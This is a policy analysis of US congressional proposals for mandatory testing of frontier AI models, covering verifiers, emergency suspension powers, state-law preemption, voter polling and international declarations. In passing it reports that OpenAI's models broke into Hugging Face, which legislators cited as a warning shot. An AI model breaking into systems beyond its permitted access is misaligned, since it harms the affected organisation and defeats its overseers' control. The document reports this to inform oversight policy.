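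Each party is also divided. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wants compulsory tests, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, thinks AI companies can police themselves. In June a group of Democrats made a deal with Republicans that other Democrats rejected within hours.

### The main bills

The table lists the main proposals from oldest to newest. A verifier is a private organisation that the government licenses to assess AI companies.

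| Bill and sponsors | Who tests | Models covered | Mandatory? | Power to block a model | State laws | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Yes; fines of at least $1 million a day | Developers that refuse to take part may not release | No preemption | In committee since 2025 |
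| Future of AI Innovation Act: Young (R), Cantwell (D) | CAISI | No fixed threshold | No | None | No preemption | Reintroduced in early 2026 |
| Great American AI Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), two more from each party | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | Frontier models from companies with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Through a court | Blocks state laws on model development for three years | June draft, since replaced |
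| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July text: the same six members | Verifiers licensed by Commerce | Over 10²⁶ operations; duties grow with company size | Yes; fines of up to $1 million a day | Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | In two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, November text: Trahan (D) | Verifiers | Frontier models | Yes | Commerce can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive | Obernolte has not signed on |
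| SAFE AI Act: Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Frontier models | Yes | Commerce can block a release | States can go further | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act: Schiff (D) | Verifiers | The most advanced models | Yes | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive | Announced on 3 December |

These are only a small part of what Congress is considering. In September, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

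### Where the parties agree

The best evidence of agreement is the support for establishing CAISI in law, so that a commerce secretary could no longer reorganise it at will. The bill with the longest history is the Future of AI Innovation Act. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, and *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026* (2026) reported that the bill had returned to the Senate with backing from both parties. The bill would have CAISI evaluate AI systems from the United States and its competitors, under a director chosen by the commerce secretary.

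Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put the same text into their draft Great American AI Act in June, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Their draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is nearly seven times what CAISI has now. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

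Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree more firmly on having a testing office than on CAISI itself. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would assign testing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and their official summary did not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill says about the new office. Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, would give testing to the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and employs many people with security clearances.

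Members of both parties have also supported testing and safety work outside legislation. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked CAISI to resume publishing its results. Senators Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote jointly to the head of the SI Force and the White House science office. They asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and hacking threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

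The Republicans and Democrats in Congress who follow AI closely agree on testing, but that agreement doesn't extend to the Republican leadership, which hasn't said that Congress needs to act at all.

### Government testers or private verifiers

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make the least change to who does the testing, since government staff would still do it. But companies could no longer decline, and would have to give the Energy Department whatever it asked for, including a model's code and weights. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing "some of this informally" and that he wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

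The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the work to private organisations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how a developer's duties in the July version grow with its size, measured over three years:

- Any developer of a frontier model has to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the model.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
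- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed verifier, which can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

An auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows a weak plan, but a verifier would have to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares the verifier's assessment to a crash test.

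The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

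On a simple reading, this is a weak test. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, which the benefits of a popular product could easily exceed. A verifier might therefore have to approve a model that most people would consider far too dangerous. The commerce department could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but the definition would still give companies a good argument against those requirements.

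The July bill also lets the new under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate such models individually.

The case for private verifiers is mainly practical. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that their methods can change faster than a statute. The Commerce Department would license the firms and step in only when a model posed an imminent danger.

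The usual objection is that companies choose and pay their own assessors. The FRONTIER Act responds with rules on conflicts of interest, an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence, and a power to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. These are serious protections, but revocation works only after something has gone wrong. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the June draft also shielded verifiers from liability. That would have given them less reason to be careful.

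The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the company released it or used it internally, so the bill would cover the period in which the Hugging Face break-in happened. The models would have to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues judge the bill the strongest of the three under discussion in December, partly because it would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer increases its models' abilities. CAISI could also require a level of human oversight that would in effect ban fully automated AI research.

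Such a plan would not need a huge budget. METR has six staff inside Anthropic. If CAISI placed six evaluators in each of the five companies that had agreed to its tests by May, it would need 30. The Institute for Progress assumed a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff. At that rate, the 30 salaries would total almost $6 million a year, about two fifths of CAISI's current funding.

But government evaluators would work for an administration that has already told CAISI to stop publishing. They would have to please their superiors, just as private verifiers have to please their clients. Much of the disagreement between the bills' sponsors is about which pressure is worse.

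Every frontier bill in the table since June would require some form of outside assessment, and Republicans have sponsored three of the five versions. Mandatory assessment therefore has support in both parties, but the sponsors are few and include no Republican leaders.

### When the government could stop a model

Some Republicans support emergency powers. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's release, development or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a suspension could last about four and a half months before the secretary had to make a new finding to renew it.

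The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. These procedures would provide much of what was missing when the administration took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, including a stated reason and a way to appeal.

The July text would also have made this new power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, though they might still have tried to justify controls on other grounds, such as competition with China.

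Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed an AI bill in July. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Requiring approval before every release has much less support. The MONITOR Act would do this, and Hashim describes it as a full licensing regime. The only sponsor Hashim names is Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The SAFE AI Act comes close, because a model would have to meet federal standards and the commerce secretary could stop its release. The act's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, described it more modestly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,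 2026), saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between these positions. A developer that refused the tests could not release its model, but a bad result would not by itself block the release. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which is the maximum for most violations under the FRONTIER Act. A company that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million. That is less than 2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, so the ban on release would probably matter more than the fine.

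Both parties have accepted that the government should be able to stop a model in an emergency, at least in the bills their AI specialists write. They have not agreed that a company should need permission when there is no emergency.

### What happens to state laws

States have passed their own laws while Congress has debated the issue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

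Most AI companies would rather follow one national law than several state laws, so preempting the state laws is the main thing Congress can offer them in return for new duties. Many Democrats and some Republicans consider that too large a concession.

Two attempts in 2025 to preempt state AI laws without adding much regulation failed. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. In December, negotiators left preemption out of the annual defence bill (Transformer post, relayed by Lightnews, 2025). Trump then signed his order against state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* places these among the White House's efforts to remove obstacles to innovation.

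Obernolte instead offered preemption along with real duties for developers. According to LawAI, he spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, and Trahan agreed partly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

House Democrats' AI commission came out against the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

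Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the preemption. The July version exempted state laws on how people use AI, child protection and the state's own purchases. But the official summary said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and gave no end date for it. The clause would stop states from imposing "new" duties, so it was unclear how much of the existing laws would survive.

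ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed the clause and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.)

That had changed by December, when none of the three bills that Hashim considers serious would override a stronger state law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act had dropped preemption, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan said they were still talking. The timing suggests that Obernolte may not accept a bill without preemption, but neither he nor Trahan has said so explicitly in public.

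Republicans are at least as divided on this subject as Democrats. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator, has drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a single federal rulebook, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). But Maloy wants to leave "room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. She has a local reason, because earlier in the year the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a fairly mild transparency bill from a Republican in Utah's legislature. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* called the intervention surprising.

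### Why Congress has not passed a law

Trump's opposition is the biggest obstacle. In September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. A Republican who backs a testing law therefore has to contradict the president on whether it is needed.

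Some have done so cautiously. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to regulate itself first, after which Congress could turn some of its rules into law. Moran has argued that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let American companies move fast. Both positions allow for a law, though probably a milder one than Hawley's.

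Another problem is that no single agency or committee has clear responsibility for testing. The bills would put the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or Homeland Security in charge, and each choice would favour different committees in Congress. The FRONTIER Act alone went to two House committees (Energy and Commerce, and Science), according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The choice of agency also affects how open the testing would be. Trahan wants the work done in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", an implicit criticism of the National Security Agency's leading role in the June order.

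In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had not released it by mid-September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was helping them. Cantwell, his Democratic counterpart, was not part of those talks. She opposes light regulation, and she opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. In October she published her own framework, built on six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

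Democrats disagree about how much to demand. Trahan calls her bill a start, and Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has cited it as an example of the party's work on AI. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the July version, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has proposed a much more radical bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

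The companies are divided too. Some in the industry objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But both AI safety groups and companies later endorsed the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a single national standard and against candidates who favour strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

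Anthropic showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, assess companies periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also override some state laws.

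Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The second point is plausible if the bill would have replaced powers such as export controls, which have no such threshold. Anthropic answered that the draft contained policies it had been openly promoting since June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after more criticism, the company said it would revise the text.

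Delay used to suit the companies that wanted no regulation at all, but it now hurts them because states are passing their own laws. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* points out that opponents spent a year blocking federal rules, and Illinois then passed its own bill requiring audits.

### The push for a vote in September

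In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave supporters of legislation a concrete example. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill both appeared that same week, on 23 July. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors began work on it long before the break-in, so the incident increased the pressure for a law more than it changed what they proposed.

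In August, Subramanyam asked for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Three days later, Schiff asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and called for independent monitors inside every AI company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

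On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to both parties' leaders, asking them to move quickly. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots", as quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Obernolte, Trahan, Beyer, Jacobs and Lieu all signed, so sponsors of competing bills were willing to ask for action together.

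On the same day, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act fully met only the demand for mandatory independent evaluations.

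Republican leaders did not schedule a vote. Johnson said on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China, although the main testing bills did not propose one. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two weeks later, the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord. The accord fitted Johnson's preference for self-regulation and gave Republican leaders a reason to wait.

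### What the midterms change

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control of Congress in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by 3 January 2027. This is probably one reason Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published new texts in November and December, when almost no time was left to pass them.

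The majority party chooses committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote. Cantwell would be the natural choice to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, and Jeffries would be the likely speaker of the House. A weak federal law that overrides strong state laws now has little chance of passing because its main opponents will control the agenda. Democrats can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help, and could use them to find out what is in the unpublished testing framework and who ordered CAISI to stop publishing.

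Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach either threshold. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act and Obernolte's talks with Trahan may therefore matter more after the election than before, and preemption could return as a condition of Republican support.

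Democrats also have to decide how much power to give an administration they distrust. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Trump signed it on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. For almost all of those 18 months, Trump's commerce secretary would have the emergency power without the federal standards and tests that are supposed to guide its use.

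## Do American voters agree, and how far can the polls be trusted?

Congress has not passed a testing law, but most voters in both parties tell pollsters that they want advanced AI models tested. The size of that majority is less clear, because between 59% and 89% of Americans supported some kind of outside check in 2026, depending on the question. Many of those supporters probably hadn't thought much about the issue before a pollster asked.

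### What the pollsters asked

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that runs polls to inform policymakers, asked the most detailed questions. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, just over a week after Trump signed his order. One question described government experts testing the most advanced models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, which is roughly what CAISI does. It then gave the argument that testing could catch serious risks early, and the opposing argument that it could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents supported "government safety testing on AI models", 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

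The institute also asked people to choose between pairs of policies. One choice was between letting companies decide whether to submit their best models to the government and requiring them to do so. Another was between no regulation and "regulatory guardrails", which would include measures to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control.

Other pollsters asked about somewhat different things:

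- The Institute for Family Studies had YouGov ask about the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. The claim that Americans favour testing by 20 to 1 comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, which reports 82% in favour, 4% against and 14% neutral.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) polled only Republican voters. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the question was whether they supported a plan Trump was considering to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release.
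- The University of Maryland asked whether new AI programs should have to "first pass a government-designed test". But Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) makes clear that this meant programs that make decisions about people, for example on loans or hiring, and not frontier models.
- The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center asked a more general question, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

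| Poll | Dates and sample in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June, 1,007 likely voters | Supports government testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Guardrails rather than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
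| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May, 1,000 people | Supports White House vetting | 82% | 79% of Harris voters | 90% of Trump voters |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May, 750 Republican voters | Supports Trump's testing plan | Not asked | Not asked | 77% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 11–26 February, 2,509 adults | Government test for AI that makes decisions about people | 78% | 82% | 78% |
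| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Government has done too little | 68% | 80% | 58% |

The highest figure comes from Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), in which 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In the same poll, 80% supported letting the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Verasight, a polling company, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and paid for the survey itself.

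### Why the figures differ

The result of a forced choice depends heavily on the alternative. In the June survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was guardrails. The 78% for guardrails over no regulation mostly shows how few people want no rules. The 65% for required review is more useful, because both options were real proposals in Washington and the institute described them without arguing for either.

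People also care who does the testing. The same survey asked about a bill that would make companies test their own most powerful systems before release, again with arguments from both sides. The bill got 71% support, 12 points more than testing by government experts. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall, 2025) reported a similar preference in a Gallup survey a year earlier, when 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems before release and 48% thought the government should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so this wasn't a rejection of government testing. But voters do seem to prefer testing by companies or independent experts, which should encourage supporters of bills that rely on private verifiers.

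Leaving out "not sure" answers also raises the other percentages. Verasight's four answers on independent review, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100%, so they include no "not sure" group. If the AI Policy Institute had counted only people with an opinion, its 59% would have become 72%.

Linking a proposal to the president changes which voters support it. The Institute for Family Studies found an 11-point gap between Trump and Harris voters when it described vetting as a White House proposal. When it asked about national security evaluations without mentioning the White House, the two groups were equally supportive. ARI's question named Trump and came straight after one about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI. This may explain why ARI found 12 points more support among Republicans than the AI Policy Institute did, although the samples also differed.

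Poll results can also depend on whether the question describes the models as dangerous. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that "pose a national security threat". That wording would explain why more voters supported blocking than testing, but the hard part in practice is deciding which models pose such a threat.

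### Online panels and interested sponsors

The AI Policy Institute and the University of Maryland both used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, but volunteers may still differ from everyone else in ways that weighting doesn't correct. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey, says that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov also relies on volunteers.

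Better evidence comes from pollsters who select people at random. Annenberg does this and still found a majority in each party for more regulation. Quinnipiac University, which has traditionally called random phone numbers, surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Online panels therefore can't explain the majority, though they may affect its size.

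Several of these polls come from groups that want more regulation, but that probably doesn't explain the majorities they find, since universities without an obvious stake find majorities too. Sponsors have more influence over which questions they ask and how they present the answers. For example, the AI Policy Institute reports that 70% want states to keep some authority over AI. That figure combines the 20% who would let states set their own rules with the 50% who would let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". But those 50% seem willing to let a federal law take over. An opponent of state laws could add them to the 16% who would bar states from regulating and report that 66% accept preemption, at least once Congress acts.

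One of the institute's questions was also out of date. It described officials as considering an executive order on safety review, although Trump had signed his order eight days earlier.

### Can a poll of 1,000 people compare the parties?

In the June survey, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing, but the difference could be due to chance.

The stated margin of error, 4.2 points, applies to the whole sample of 1,007. The sample included only about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats, and the error grows as the group gets smaller, in proportion to the square root of the sample size:

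- For Republicans, the margin is 4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 340), or about 7.2 points.
- For Democrats, it is 4.2 × √(1,007 ÷ 350), or about 7.1 points.
- For the gap between them, the two errors combine to √(7.2² + 7.1²), or about 10 points.

The 9-point lead is smaller than that. If the parties did not differ, about 8% of such polls would still show a gap at least this large in either direction.

The shortcut works reasonably well where it can be checked. A May survey of 1,117 adults by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, had an overall margin of error of 3.8 points. The shortcut gives 6.3 points for the 412 Republicans and 5.8 for the 486 Democrats, compared with published margins of 5.9 and 5.8. But these calculations assume random selection, so the real uncertainty in an opt-in panel is probably larger.

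The margin of error also weakens claims that the parties agree. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", partly because 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats supported a formal review process. With a 10-point margin of error on that gap, true Republican support could be anywhere from 12 points higher than Democratic support to 8 points lower. On two questions that offered a choice between safety review and a more hands-off approach, support for safety review was 12 points higher among Democrats, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

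The parties clearly differ on broader questions. Annenberg found a 22-point gap, with a margin of error of only about 7 points because its party samples were larger. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October found that majorities of both parties, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. Some of this gap may reflect Democrats' dislike of how Trump's government is handling AI rather than a different view of AI itself.

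### What happens when testing has a price

Support doesn't seem to collapse when pollsters mention that AI development might slow, which makes it more meaningful. Quinnipiac mentioned this drawback and still found 86% support, and in Gallup's 2025 survey 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. By comparison, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) records 76% of adults agreeing that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, in response to a question that mentioned no drawback.

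The University of Maryland tried hardest to present the case against regulation. In its 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, people read arguments for and against before deciding, and experts from both sides had reviewed the text. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% favoured a government test for AI that makes decisions about people, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the 2026 surveys in competitive states and districts, people answered the question without reading any arguments, as the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) shows. Support there ranged from 71% to 85%, so reading the objections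 seems to have changed few minds. Nobody has run the same experiment with a question about frontier models.

Support for AI safety is weaker, at least among Trump's voters, when it is weighed against competition with China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (May 2026) reports how they chose between making AI safe, even if China develops it faster, and moving as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. Both shares are far below the support Republicans give to testing in most other polls. Trump himself uses competition with China as an argument against regulation.

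Voters do not necessarily put competition with China first, though. In AP-NORC's September survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

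### Do voters care enough to act on it?

Many people have opinions about AI without having followed the arguments over testing. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, although only 2% of all respondents were unsure about his overall job performance.

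Neither party had much of an advantage on AI before the midterms. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) found the parties tied at 17% on AI in June, while 34% of respondents were not sure, compared with 14% on the economy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue has little reason to switch parties over it.

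Questions about importance can also mislead. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, for the Rainey Center, reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But respondents can call any number of issues important, and this question combined regulation with jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that AI was not the top issue for most Americans and should not be.

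When AI became a campaign issue, it was largely because of data centres and jobs. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes candidates from both parties running against AI expansion. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and the summer. The share who thought the government had done too little on AI rose only from 65% to 68% over the same period, which could be chance. Data centres can affect people's electricity bills, while a missed test result usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

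Safety did get some attention just before the vote. On 30 October, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported another large majority. But polls taken before an election can't show what decided it, and the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of a demand for testing because so few voters trusted them more on AI. Republican leaders who declined to schedule a vote on testing in September probably thought this would do them little political harm.

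### Britain and Europe

British polls show similar support. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. A few months later, in a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of Britons backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. When Demand Progress asked Americans almost the same question, 76% said yes. However, both sponsors favour regulation, and neither question mentioned any drawbacks.

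Surveys across the European Union have focused more on AI at work. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% of respondents agreed that AI in the workplace needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, but this is weak evidence of support for testing frontier models. The EU has binding rules for such models, while Britain still has none, despite the large majorities in British polls.

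## How far do governments agree with one another?

Governments readily sign statements in favour of testing AI models, and the institutes of nine countries and the European Union have begun to agree on how to test them. They do much less to share access to the models. An institute that wants to examine an unreleased model usually has to ask the developer, and no government has announced that it will accept another's test result in place of its own.

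### What the declarations promise

| Statement | Words on testing | Who backed it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers are responsible for safety, "including through systems for safety testing" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and Britain | Any duty to let outsiders test |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies should consider "internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | 16 companies at first, including one now called Z.ai | Who decides what is appropriate |
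| Paris statement, February 2025 | Safety is one of several subjects for "a global reflection" | 58 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Any promise to test frontier models |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Concrete commitments |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Who would enforce it |
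| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Six countries and ten companies at first | Deadlines and shared risk limits |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed, and they require very little of their signatories. China was not in the smaller group at Bletchley that agreed to work together on evaluations.

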